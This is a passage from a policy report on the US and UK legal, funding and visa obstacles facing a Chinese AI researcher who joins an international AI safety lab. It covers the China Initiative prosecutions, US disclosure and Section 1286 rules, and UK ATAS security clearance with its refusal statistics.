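If the team in California travels to Geneva, the Hangzhou researcher can work with them without an American visa, but the Americans take on a legal risk. Their federal grants have rules about foreign posts, foreign pay and Chinese institutions, and between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department prosecuted about two dozen academics, mostly over paperwork. An American scientist who remembers those cases may turn down a post beside Chinese colleagues even if she has nothing to hide.

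### How the China Initiative worked

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The department asked prosecutors around the country to look for cases connected with China, and they used existing laws.

Espionage is hard to prove against a university scientist, who publishes most of what she finds. According to Law360's *'Overheated'*, an analysis of the prosecutions, the overwhelming majority of the academics charged were accused of making errors in government paperwork or false statements to investigators.

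Wire fraud was the heavier charge, with a maximum of 20 years in prison. It means using electronic communications to get money by deceit. Prosecutors argued that a professor who hid a Chinese post when applying for a grant had cheated the funding agency out of the money. Some also argued that he had cheated his university out of his salary.

Making a false statement to the government carries up to five years in prison. The lie must be material, meaning it could influence a decision the agency has to make. Several cases failed because prosecutors could not prove materiality or intent.

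### Gang Chen

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came from China and became an American citizen. Federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021. A grand jury then indicted him on two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a foreign bank account, and one of making a false statement in a tax return.

The Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* alleges that Chen had advised Chinese officials since 2012, had joined at least two Chinese talent programmes, and did not disclose his Chinese ties to the Energy Department, which gave him a grant. It also alleges that he received about $29 million in foreign funding, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, and kept more than $10,000 in a Chinese bank account without telling the tax authorities.

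MIT itself had supported the collaboration with the Shenzhen university, and some of the posts were unpaid or came through MIT, according to Fox Business' *US dismisses criminal charges against MIT professor accused of hiding China ties*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. An Energy Department official told prosecutors that Chen had no duty to disclose the posts at the time, and that he did not believe the department would have refused the grant had it known about them. This undercut the claim that the omission mattered to the grant decision, and prosecutors dropped every charge in January 2022.

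The case against Chen lasted 371 days (Samson, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 2026). By its end, his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (Axios, 2022) reports that MIT paid his legal costs and that more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him. Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer whom prosecutors accused of hiding a Chinese post from NASA, had no such help. His university fired him after his arrest and reinstated him only after a judge cleared him.

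### Feng Tao

Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, did hide something, but his case began with an attempt at extortion. According to the Tenth Circuit's 2024 ruling on his appeal, *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, a visiting scholar quarrelled with him over authorship of their work and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy" unless he paid her $300,000. He ignored her. She sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later posed as other people to make more accusations.

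The FBI found no evidence of espionage, but it did find that Tao had ties to Fuzhou University in China. In 2017 he had applied for a Changjiang professorship, a prestigious award from China's Ministry of Education. Fuzhou then sent him draft contracts for five years of full-time work, with a salary, a laboratory and a home on campus, although he already had a full-time job in Kansas. He asked a colleague there about splitting his time between two universities, but pretended that the other one was German. He also recruited young researchers for a team in Fuzhou and prepared applications for Chinese grants.

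In September 2018 Tao left the disclosure section of his university's annual conflict-of-interest form blank and certified that it was complete. From December 2018 until his arrest in August 2019 he spent most of his time in China. Prosecutors never produced direct evidence that he and Fuzhou had finalised a contract.

Prosecutors charged him with ten counts and dropped two before trial. In 2022 a jury convicted him on four of the remaining eight. The trial judge then overturned the three wire-fraud convictions, because the government had not proved a scheme to take money or property from the university or the agencies. The judge sentenced him to time served and two years of supervised release for the remaining conviction, over the blank form.

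The appeal court overturned that conviction too in July 2024, with one of its three judges dissenting. The majority assumed that the form was false but found no agency decision it could have influenced. Kansas had applied for Tao's last two federal grants in October and December 2017. The agencies had awarded both before he filled in the form, and the university never applied for another. The dissenting judge thought it enough that agencies would want such information when they award grants.

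Tao therefore won because of the timing. If Kansas had requested a new grant for him a month after he submitted the form, prosecutors could have pointed to a funding decision. The ruling does not give researchers permission to hide a Chinese post.

Tao has not got his career back either. Kansas fired him, and he sued in 2025 to regain his job. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the university must face his discrimination claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Professor Advances Claims Over 'China Initiative' Ouster* (2026). KMUW (2026), a Kansas radio station, reports that he filed a second suit in July, alleging that the university responded to the anonymous tip by notifying the Justice Department and building a case against him.

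### How many cases failed

The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021) reports that seven prosecutions had failed by September 2021. Some later cases ended in convictions or pleas. *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes a deal in which the government dropped 58 of 59 counts.

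| Researcher | Main accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five Chinese researchers, four of them in California | Mostly hiding military ties on visa forms | Prosecutors dropped all five cases in July 2021 |
| A researcher in Cleveland | Hiding a post at a Chinese university that had funded him | Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021 |
| Anming Hu, Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese post from NASA | A judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
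| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lying about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme | A jury convicted him in December 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding Chinese posts from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| Simon Ang, Arkansas | 59 counts in all | He pleaded guilty to one false statement to the FBI |
| Feng Tao, Kansas | Hiding a Chinese professorship | The last conviction fell on appeal in July 2024 |

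These are the best-known cases, so they are not a sound basis for calculating a success rate. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the Asian American advocacy group APA Justice, gives a fuller count based on the Justice Department's online list of Initiative cases. It lists 24 academics and government scientists, nine of whom had won an acquittal or dismissal. The count appears to date from late 2021, before Chen and Tao were clear of their charges. If both were among the 24, adding them would raise the nine to 11. Some of the other cases were still pending at the time.

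The department then removed several failed cases from its list without explanation. APA Justice says the removals eliminated eight of the nine failures, which would lower the failure rate in any later count from 38 per cent (nine of 24 cases) to about 6 per cent (one of 16).

Law360 made its own count and also found more dismissals than convictions among the academics. It cites documents showing that some FBI staff had doubted whether the scientists whose cases prosecutors dropped in July 2021 had broken the law.

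### Why the Justice Department ended it, and how it defends it

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 and explained his reasons in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). Civil rights groups had told him that the programme encouraged prejudice, and scientists that the grant cases frightened researchers away. Olsen concluded that grouping cases under China's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the Justice Department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

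He did not admit that it had done so. He thought genuine national security concerns had driven the department's work. He mentioned four espionage prosecutions over American government secrets, and Chinese agents who had stolen semiconductor technology and seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. When a reporter asked whether the new approach would apply to pending cases, he said the department would "continue to stand behind them", according to WFDD (2022), which carried the NPR report.

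Olsen's examples support prosecuting spies, but none of them involves a professor who left a post off a form. The better argument for the academic cases is that agencies need honest answers whether or not anyone is spying. An agency that doesn't know a grant holder has agreed to a second full-time job cannot judge whether he has time for its project. For that reason alone, Tao's behaviour justified a serious penalty from his employer, but it does not follow that the FBI should have handled it.

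Olsen's new policy came close to accepting that distinction. His division would supervise academic cases itself and consider whether the researcher intended to deceive, whether the omission was material, and whether the case involved national or economic security. In weaker cases, the agencies could use civil or administrative penalties.

### What the survey of scientists found

The best-known evidence of harm is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). It combines publication records with a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022.

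Seventy-two per cent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. Most of them feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form, a reasonable fear given the prosecutions.

Xie and colleagues warn that they used a convenience sample, since there is no national list of such scientists. People who had suffered or were angry were probably more willing to answer, and some may have given the answer they thought the surveyors wanted. Both biases would exaggerate the harm. The survey was done for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to the Chen case, and it ran while the news was covering that case's collapse. Two similar surveys gave similar results, but they could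 have the same biases.

The survey was taken once, with no earlier answers for comparison, so it cannot show how much fear the Initiative caused. When respondents explained why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hatred and violence, which had risen during the pandemic. The survey is strong evidence that many scientists were afraid in early 2022, and that investigations were a large part of the reason. It is poor evidence of how many would leave, since thinking about leaving is much easier than moving a family.

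### Departures

Xie and colleagues tracked the institutions that scientists listed on more than 2.3 million papers to see who left. A scientist of Chinese origin who moved from an American address to a Chinese one counted as a return. They compared each year with the average for 2005 to 2010.

By 2018, returns were four to five times the earlier level among junior scientists and three to four times among experienced ones. Growth then sped up, and by 2021 returns were five to six times the earlier level in most fields, though the rate of return slowed among junior life scientists. Xie and colleagues add that the number who have returned is very small compared with the number who stayed.

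Most of the increase therefore came before the Initiative began. The faster growth after 2018 is consistent with prosecutions pushing scientists out, but China was also raising its offers to returning scientists, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. Without a similar group that the Initiative did not affect, researchers cannot use publication records to separate these causes.

Samson reports that annual departures of Chinese-born scientists rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. That period starts eight years before the Initiative, so we can't tell from the increase how much the programme added.

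*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, the 2024 study closest to AI, looks at 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. It found that about half had joined American faculties since 2018 and took this as a sign that tensions had driven out older colleagues. But it also reports that the number of these professors had grown about 10 per cent a year since 2000. A group growing that fast nearly doubles in seven years, so about half its members would be newcomers even if nobody had left. The study surveyed only people who were still there, so its age pattern is weak evidence about those who had left.

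### Research output

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design to study a different programme in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support among their grant holders. By July 2021 the inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, about 90 per cent of them over ties to China. Some lost their funding or their jobs, and a few faced criminal investigation.

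Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had coauthored papers with researchers in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had coauthored only with researchers in other foreign countries. They measured whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a general fall in citations for recent papers.

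After 2018 the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 per cent fewer papers in PubMed, the main medical database, than expected from the comparison group. Citations to their PubMed papers fell by 10.1 per cent. Scientists of Asian descent lost more than others. The gap between the groups began to change in 2019, before the pandemic, with no similar trend in earlier years.

Most of the effect must have come through scientists whom nobody investigated. About 190 people, roughly one in 180 of the group, had China-related cases. Even if all of them had stopped publishing, the group's output would have fallen by only about half a per cent, unless they were unusually productive. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with China.

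The study cannot separate the effect of the NIH inquiries from that of the China Initiative, which began in the same year and frightened the same people. After 2020, China's pandemic restrictions may also have hurt American scientists with Chinese partners more than others. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because a scientist who loses a Chinese co-author also loses readers among that co-author's colleagues. AI researchers rarely depend on NIH money, so the effect on them may differ in size, but the lesson that a few hundred inquiries can change the habits of tens of thousands of people probably applies to them too.

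*Pandora's Box*, an article on politics in medical research, reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then the NIH director, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues.

### Disclosure and talent programmes

Researchers still have to disclose their outside ties now that the Initiative has ended. Anyone who applies for a federal research grant must list their posts, paid or unpaid, and all other support for their research, including foreign support. If a researcher leaves something out, agencies can reject the application, stop the grant or bar the researcher from future funding, and a deliberate lie is still a crime. Universities have their own disclosure forms. The University of Kansas asked its professors to report outside commitments every year and any significant new financial interest within 30 days.

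The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bans people on federal research grants from joining a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Researchers must certify when they apply, and every year while the grant lasts, that they do not belong to one. Employees of the federal research agencies may not join any foreign talent programme.

A programme is malign only if it meets two conditions. It must offer pay or other benefits in return for something improper, such as passing on intellectual property without permission, hiding the post from an American agency, or accepting a contract the scientist cannot end. Its sponsor must also be in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain American government lists. Tao's Changjiang professorship would probably have met both conditions if he had accepted terms that conflicted with his American grants.

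Under the act, agencies may not use the ban to stop researchers from publishing uncontrolled information or joining international projects based on open and reciprocal exchange. A joint safety lab in Geneva seems to fit that description well. But the protection does not apply if an institution on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list funds, organises or manages the activity.

### The Section 1286 list

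Under Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, the Pentagon lists foreign institutions that it considers a threat to American research. In July 2026 it added Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University. The list now covers 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks.

Since 1 October 2025, the start of fiscal 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, as The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears* also reports. For everyone else the list serves as a warning, and the Department of War (2026) advises American universities and companies to use "strict caution" before collaborating or sharing data with a listed institution. It plans to update the list at least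 once a year.

The addition of Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the list matters to an AI lab because they are civilian universities and two of the strongest in China. A scientist at Shanghai AI Lab, one of the institutes whose work is closest to the lab's own, could easily hold a second post at either. Because the list is updated every year, a co-author's university can also be acceptable when a project begins but listed before the paper appears.

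As the press describes it, the funding ban tied to the list concerns collaboration with institutions, unlike Proclamation 10043, the visa order that counts a degree no matter how old it is. A researcher who left Shanghai Jiao Tong eight years ago does not bring the university into a project, but a Pentagon official could reasonably decide that the university is involved if she is on leave from a post there and intends to go back.

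### Attempts to bring the Initiative back or bar joint work

In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to advance a spending package with language directing the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Tom Cole, a Republican congressman, said the language was needed to counter Chinese theft of technology. Lawmakers removed the language in January 2026, after 82 groups supported a letter of protest.

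Some lawyers think the China Initiative has in effect returned. Robert Fisher, who defended Chen, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", according to Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. Fisher said scrutiny of academics with Chinese links had risen sharply, though most investigations had not led to charges. Seth (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reported similar claims from immigration lawyers and activists.

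Defence lawyers' accounts are weaker evidence than counts of prosecutions, because these lawyers see the people who are in trouble, and an investigation without charges leaves no public record that others could check. Even without charges, an inquiry can freeze a grant or end a job, as happened to some of the scientists in the NIH cases.

A bill now before Congress could matter more to the lab than the Initiative's name. In May 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, both Republicans, introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. According to LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Push Bill to Block China from Accessing American Research Funds*, it would bar federally funded institutions from joint research, co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges with entities on American restricted lists. Agencies could grant waivers for national security, scientific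 advancement or public health, but would have to notify Congress.

The report describes the bill in one passage as restricting how researchers spend federal money, and in another as restricting the institutions that receive it. Under the second, broader description, a professor at a state university could not write a paper with a colleague from Fudan even in her own time. The bill was only a proposal in May, and its progress since then is unclear. An American university joining the lab should have a lawyer check the bill's current status and wording.

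### A professor with a federal grant

Suppose the Hangzhou researcher's partner is an associate professor in California. The National Science Foundation pays for his interpretability research, and a Pentagon grant pays one of his doctoral students. The Geneva lab offers him a paid post for one day a week and wants him to write a paper with the Hangzhou researcher.

He should tell his university about the post and get its written approval before he signs anything. Many American universities allow about one day a week of outside work, so the time may not be a problem. He must also add up his commitments, because if his grant pays him for July and he spends July in Geneva on the lab's salary, he has been paid twice for the same month. Once he takes the post, he should list it on every grant application and annual report, even if the lab stops paying him and he keeps only the title.

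A lab funded by European governments is not a Chinese talent programme. But if China contributes 15 per cent of the budget as a member state, a cautious university lawyer could ask whether China is partly sponsoring an American researcher's post. The lab can address this by paying American staff from other members' contributions and keeping records of it. Their contracts should let them resign at any time, disclose their posts to anyone, and put their American grant obligations first. Those clauses remove most of the features that would make a programme malign.

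Like other American taxpayers, he must also report his foreign bank accounts if they together hold more than $10,000 at any point in the year. A few months of Swiss salary would pass that limit. One of the four charges against Chen was for failing to make this report.

He should ask his co-author for all her current affiliations, including unpaid posts and the employer she is on leave from. He should check each one against the Section 1286 list and the Commerce Department's Entity List, and check again before they submit the paper. If her only affiliations are the company in Hangzhou and the lab, and neither is listed, the National Science Foundation grant is no obstacle to the paper. They should work with open-weight models and published methods, because he may need an export licence to share controlled technology with her.

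His doctoral student's case needs more care, because if she joins the project and a second Chinese co-author turns out to hold a post at Fudan, Pentagon money will be paying for research that involves a listed institution. The professor can keep her off the paper, pay her from another source or ask the Pentagon's programme officer for a written decision. Keeping her off is simplest, but she would lose a publication because of a rule she may never have heard of.

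Finally, he should save a dated copy of each agency's disclosure instructions. The dispute in the Chen case was partly over what the Energy Department had required of applicants in 2017, and few people keep the instructions for a form they filled in four years earlier.

These checks might take him a few days and his university several weeks. The same paperwork probably feels more dangerous to someone born in China, and the survey suggests that many would rather decline the offer. The lab would then lose the Americans who speak Chinese and know the Chinese laboratories best.

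### What Washington would have to put in writing

Olsen's speech contains the closest thing to an official assurance. He said that if researchers voluntarily correct past omissions and settle the matter with their agency, this would count against prosecuting them. That helps someone who discovers an old mistake, but it only describes how prosecutors intend to use their discretion. Researchers cannot enforce it in court, and it does not bind later administrations or cover a future post at a joint lab.

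A useful assurance would name the lab and come from each office that could cause trouble:

- The research agencies would rule that a post at the lab is not a malign talent programme, and say what share or kind of Chinese funding would change that.
- The Pentagon would say whether a scientist on leave from a listed university counts as the lab's employee or the university's.
- The Commerce Department would confirm which projects need no export licence.
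- The Justice Department would accept one standard disclosure as sufficient for every agency, and promise to leave honest mistakes to the agencies.

A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would prosecute a planned deal under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials. The department answers in writing, and a favourable opinion creates a legal presumption that the deal complies with the act. Congress could set up the same procedure for posts at the lab. Even without it, a letter from the department would help, since American courts sometimes excuse people who reasonably relied on an official's statement that their conduct was lawful.

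According to Samson, the lawyers at the June panel saw enforcement shifting from criminal to civil cases. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from someone who obtained federal money dishonestly. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, so a jealous colleague could bring a case without persuading the FBI. The assurance should therefore say that the department will ask courts to dismiss such suits when they concern a post that the researcher disclosed.

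American officials would hesitate to sign any of this for the same reason Chinese officials hesitate to approve a trip. A first agreement covering ten named people in the open tier for two years is more likely to succeed than one covering everyone.

Even a perfect letter would not have spared Tao the investigation, because he hid his post and somebody with a grudge reported him. It would have helped Chen more, but the FBI could still have investigated him. American scientists therefore need to know what their employer will do if that happens. MIT paid for Chen's defence and the University of Tennessee dismissed Hu, so a careful candidate would ask her university how it would respond. The lab could also pay for a lawyer and up to a year's salary for any staff member whose government investigates work that the lab assigned and the scientist disclosed.

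## Getting security clearance to work in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of Proclamation 10043. British officials examine applicants one at a time through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), a security clearance that many foreign researchers need before they can apply for a visa. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry, runs ATAS to stop foreign students and researchers from learning things in Britain that could help a weapons programme. The scheme started in November 2007, according to HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023*.

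Suppose a British university offers the Hangzhou researcher the same two-year post that the Geneva lab did.

### Which passports and which jobs

Whether a scientist needs an ATAS certificate depends first on nationality. The FCDO's current guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the whole European Union. Citizens of China, Russia and Iran need a certificate, as do citizens of India, Israel and Brazil. A dual national is exempt if she holds a valid passport from an exempt country and has linked her British visa to it. Foreigners with permanent residence in Britain are also exempt.

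If an American and a Chinese scientist accept identical jobs on the same day, the American can apply for a visa at once, but the Chinese scientist must first wait for a certificate and will therefore start later.

A non-exempt applicant for a sponsored job needs a certificate only if the job meets four conditions, which are in *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS*:

- The employer that sponsors her visa also holds a licence to sponsor foreign students.
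- The job falls under one of 21 occupation codes.
- It includes research at PhD level or above.
- The research is in a listed subject.

The ATAS subject list covers research in artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics, along with most of biology, physics and engineering. For taught master's degrees, the list has only seven subjects, such as physics and aeronautical engineering, and AI is not one of them. A Chinese student can therefore take a taught master's in AI without ATAS clearance, but needs it to begin a doctorate in the field.

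The occupation codes include university teachers, research managers and "other researchers, unspecified discipline", so the Hangzhou researcher would almost certainly need a certificate for the post on deception in AI models. The codes do not include programmers or other IT professionals, so an engineer hired to run the university's computing cluster might not need one, even though she could have access to more sensitive material than the researcher. In the tiered lab described earlier, running the cluster is restricted-tier work, so the lab could not rely on ATAS to vet everyone with sensitive access. A university also could not avoid the scheme by calling a researcher a programmer, because the occupation code has to fit the job.

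### What the applicant sends in

The Hangzhou researcher can apply without a signed contract once she and the university have agreed a statement of her research. She fills in a free online form with her studies, her current and past employers, every paper she has published, her passport details and the source of her funding. She explains any gaps in her employment and why she wants to work in this field. She names two referees, ideally people who have known her for more than three years, one of them from her home country.

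If she has not yet told her company that she plans to leave, a former professor would be a safer home referee than her manager in Hangzhou, because asking him would reveal her plans.

Officials check the form against academic and official records. If they cannot confirm a detail, or find an inconsistency that the applicant has not explained, they treat it as false information and refuse the application. This could hurt an honest applicant whose company won't confirm what she did there. Applicants may use an AI tool to tidy their prose, but officials will refuse an application that includes a detail the tool invented.

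The FCDO tells applicants to allow at least 30 working days, or six weeks, and offers no fast track. Waits can be longer from April to August, when more people apply. Loughborough University issues the document that supports a work visa only after the researcher has her certificate, according to its *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* page, so she applies for the visa last.

She can use the certificate in a visa application for six months after the FCDO issues it. If China's approval to leave takes longer than that, she has to apply for a new certificate. Applying to the FCDO about two months after her employer asks the Chinese authorities for approval would leave room for delays in either process.

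### After a refusal or a change of project

A refused applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same research at the same institution, but she may apply straight away for a different project or to a different university. She can also appeal by emailing the ATAS team, although the guidance mentions neither a deadline for the answer nor a right to know the reasons. Without reasons, she can't tell whether officials objected to her, her old university or the project.

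A certificate covers one piece of research. If the scientist changes employer or job title, or the content or scope of her project changes, she needs a new certificate before she starts the new work. Research directors rarely plan in that much detail two years ahead. Moving her from verification protocols to interpretability could take another six weeks, in addition to clearing the change with her Chinese sponsor.

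The university should ask for a visa that covers the whole post, because a scientist needs a new certificate for each new visa. People who have worked in Britain for years can fail when they reapply. Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet citing a Guardian investigation, reports that five Chinese scientists at Imperial College London failed clearance although they already held posts there.

### Would a lab outside a university need it?

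Under current rules, scientists joining an international AI safety lab in the United Kingdom would probably not need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The scheme applies only to employers that also hold a student sponsor licence, which in practice means universities and some research institutes that train students. A private AI company in London without that licence can hire a Chinese scientist to work on its newest model without ATAS clearance, but she would need clearance to do interpretability research for publication at a university.

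Exempting companies is odd if the aim is to protect the most sensitive AI knowledge. The scheme's history helps explain it, because ATAS began with students and the government extended it to university researchers in 2021. Companies also have their own reasons to guard their secrets, but the exemption applies however dangerous their work is.

An international safety lab could be set up either way, and the visa route matters as well.

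| Visa route | Lab inside a university | Independent lab whose sponsor has no student licence |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled Worker, for a sponsored job | Certificate before the visa application | No certificate |
| Government Authorised Exchange, for temporary placements | Certificate before the visa application | No certificate |
| High Potential Individual, for recent graduates of leading foreign universities | Certificate before research starts | No certificate |
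| Standard Visitor, for academic visits of up to 12 months | Certificate before research starts | No certificate |
| Global Talent, for established or promising researchers | No certificate for a research job | No certificate |

The Global Talent visa is the simplest for a strong candidate. She does not need an employer to sponsor her, and she can change jobs without asking the Home Office, the interior ministry. However, she normally needs either an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, or a qualifying funded research post. As with America's J and H-1B visas, the check depends partly on the type of visa, so the same scientist in the same office could need ATAS clearance on a Skilled Worker visa but not on a Global Talent visa.

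A lab created by treaty might not need any of this, because ATAS exempts people who are exempt from British immigration control, and the government can grant that status to staff of international organisations.

A lab without a student licence would avoid ATAS and save at least six weeks per hire, but it would have no ATAS clearance to reassure partners. An American developer will want to know who checked the Chinese staff. The lab would therefore need its own vetting, and the institution-based checks proposed earlier would be enough. If it took on doctoral students, it would need a university partner to register them, and their research would come under ATAS anyway.

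### Refusals since 2016

Technology Times reports that the early figures come from a freedom of information request by the Guardian. Official totals for later years are in the annual reports on export controls, most recently HM Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2023 and 2025 reports give the ATAS totals in a section that has no entry for the scheme in HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025). The FCDO gave a percentage for 2024 to the magazine Times Higher Education, which published it in *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026).

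| Year | Refused | Out of | Refusal rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | Not reported | Unknown | Technology Times |
| 2020 | 128 | Not reported | Unknown | Technology Times |
| 2021 | 951 | Not reported | Unknown | Technology Times |
| 2022 | 1,104 | About 50,000 applications | 2.2% | Technology Times |
| 2023 | 1,683 | 34,528 decisions | 4.9% | HM Government |
| 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | About 3% | Times Higher Education |
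| 2025 | 1,343 | 29,713 decisions | 4.5% | HM Government |

The rates for 2023 and 2025 are refusals divided by all decisions (approvals plus refusals). The 2022 rate is refusals divided by applications, which makes it look lower. HM Government described the number of applications in 2023 as similar to the year before, yet officials made only about 34,500 decisions in 2023, far fewer than 50,000. If 2022 had a similar number of decisions, its refusal rate was closer to 3.2 per cent. Refusals rose by about half from 2022 to 2023, but the rate probably did not double.

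Between 2020 and 2022 the government widened the scheme, first to advanced conventional weapons technology and then to researchers as well as students. Adding researchers explains only part of the rise in refusals. Of the 1,104 people refused in 2022, 839 were students, over six times the total for 2020, when the scheme covered only students. Officials had become stricter, or the wider weapons category led to many more refusals, or both.

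Officials refuse researchers more often than students. In 2025 they approved 4,371 researchers and refused 346, a refusal rate of 7.3 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for students. The rate for researchers was 7.8 per cent in 2023. A lab that hires experienced people should plan on the researchers' rate, or about one refusal in every 14 decisions.

### What the refusal rate leaves out

The first omission is delay. Ministers say officials process 98 per cent of applications within 30 working days. There were about 35,000 applications in 2025, so the remaining 2 per cent would be about 700 people. A scientist whose funding starts on a fixed date can lose her place while she waits. Straightforward cases go quickly, so the slow ones are probably concentrated among people with backgrounds like the Hangzhou researcher's.

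Applicants can withdraw at any point before a decision, and one who gives up in the fifth month and goes to Zurich is not counted as a refusal. The 35,000 applications in 2025 exceed that year's decisions by about 5,000. Some of these were probably still waiting at the end of December, and the two totals may not count quite the same things, but some may be withdrawals. The refusal figures also leave out people who never apply because a friend was refused, and candidates passed over by professors who quietly prefer someone with a German passport. The American visa figures leave out the same groups.

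The rate also is not specific to Chinese applicants. When asked in Parliament how many Chinese nationals it had refused, the FCDO said it does not publish decisions by country because ATAS is "country-agnostic", according to a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament, an unofficial site. The description is accurate only for people who have to apply, since the scheme exempts 38 nationalities.

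Figures from Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial suggest that most people refused there were Chinese, Technology Times reports. Calculating the refusal rate for Chinese applicants also requires knowing how many applied. As an invented example, if Chinese citizens made up 40 per cent of decisions in 2025 and 80 per cent of refusals, their refusal rate would be 9 per cent. If they made up 70 per cent of decisions and 60 per cent of refusals, it would be under 4 per cent. The published figures cannot rule out either case. They also do not separate AI from chemistry or missile engineering, so nobody outside the FCDO knows the odds for a Chinese AI researcher.

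### The complaints in Parliament

Wendy Chamberlain, a Liberal Democrat MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, obtained a half-hour debate on the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) on 13 January 2026. She accepted that Britain needs the checks but complained about waits of up to six months and the lack of anyone to ask about them, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2026).

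About a quarter of St Andrews's skilled worker visa applications the previous year involved ATAS, she said, and a tenth of its ATAS students had their start dates affected. The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive universities, had told her of researchers who gave up and went to other countries, and of large companies that pulled out of university projects because they could not wait. The group had earlier warned that "severe delays" were endangering research in medicine, engineering and computer science, Research Professional News reported. Universities UK, which represents universities more widely, has also called the delays unacceptable. Times Higher Education reports that one university had 89 students awaiting clearance in October 2022.

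These complaints come from employers who want their staff quickly, and nobody has published a count of the projects lost. Still, the complaints are consistent with the 98 per cent figure. A university with 200 ATAS applicants could have four who wait for months, and a project would stop if one of those four were the only person who could run it.

Chamberlain's main example was a Syrian academic at St Andrews whose father died while he was renewing his visa. He missed the funeral because leaving would have meant restarting his visa and ATAS applications. Chamberlain's office had only a public email address for ATAS, and when she telephoned the FCDO's helpline, the person who answered did not know that the FCDO ran the scheme. The ATAS check itself took about 14 days, well within the standard, so the case is better evidence of a rigid renewal process than of slow vetting. A Chinese scientist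 whose mother fell ill during a renewal would face the same choice, with the added risk that China might not let her leave again.

Chamberlain suggested a realistic target of 40 or 50 days, a formal service agreement with universities, and a contact point for urgent cases. Seema Malhotra, the junior foreign minister who replied, said that applications had doubled from about 17,000 in 2017 and that some complex cases needed checks outside the FCDO's control. She promised faster sorting of simple cases, extra staff for difficult ones and better IT, and expressed regret over the Syrian case. Six days later another minister, Stephen Doughty, wrote that no new service standard was necessary, as Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026) records. Neither reply gave universities a way to find out why a particular application was delayed.

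A lab could reduce the problem without any change in policy by recruiting in September for a start the following spring. Its applications would avoid the summer rush, and even a four-month wait would not leave a project without staff.

### Is the screening too weak?

The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank with hawkish views on China, thinks ATAS lets in too many people. It found 852 scientists at British universities who worked on any of seven sensitive subjects and had links to Chinese universities in the Australian defence universities tracker. Of these, 377 had links to universities that the tracker rates very high risk. Oxford had the most, with 100. The society said such people would be banned from almost all postgraduate study in the United States.

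That overstates American policy. Only 151 of the 852 came from the Seven Sons, the universities that Proclamation 10043 most clearly covers, and 183 had links only to universities rated medium or low risk. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought officials were reading the proclamation narrowly, and on that reading many of the 852 could still have studied in America. The society also said it was not accusing any of them of theft.

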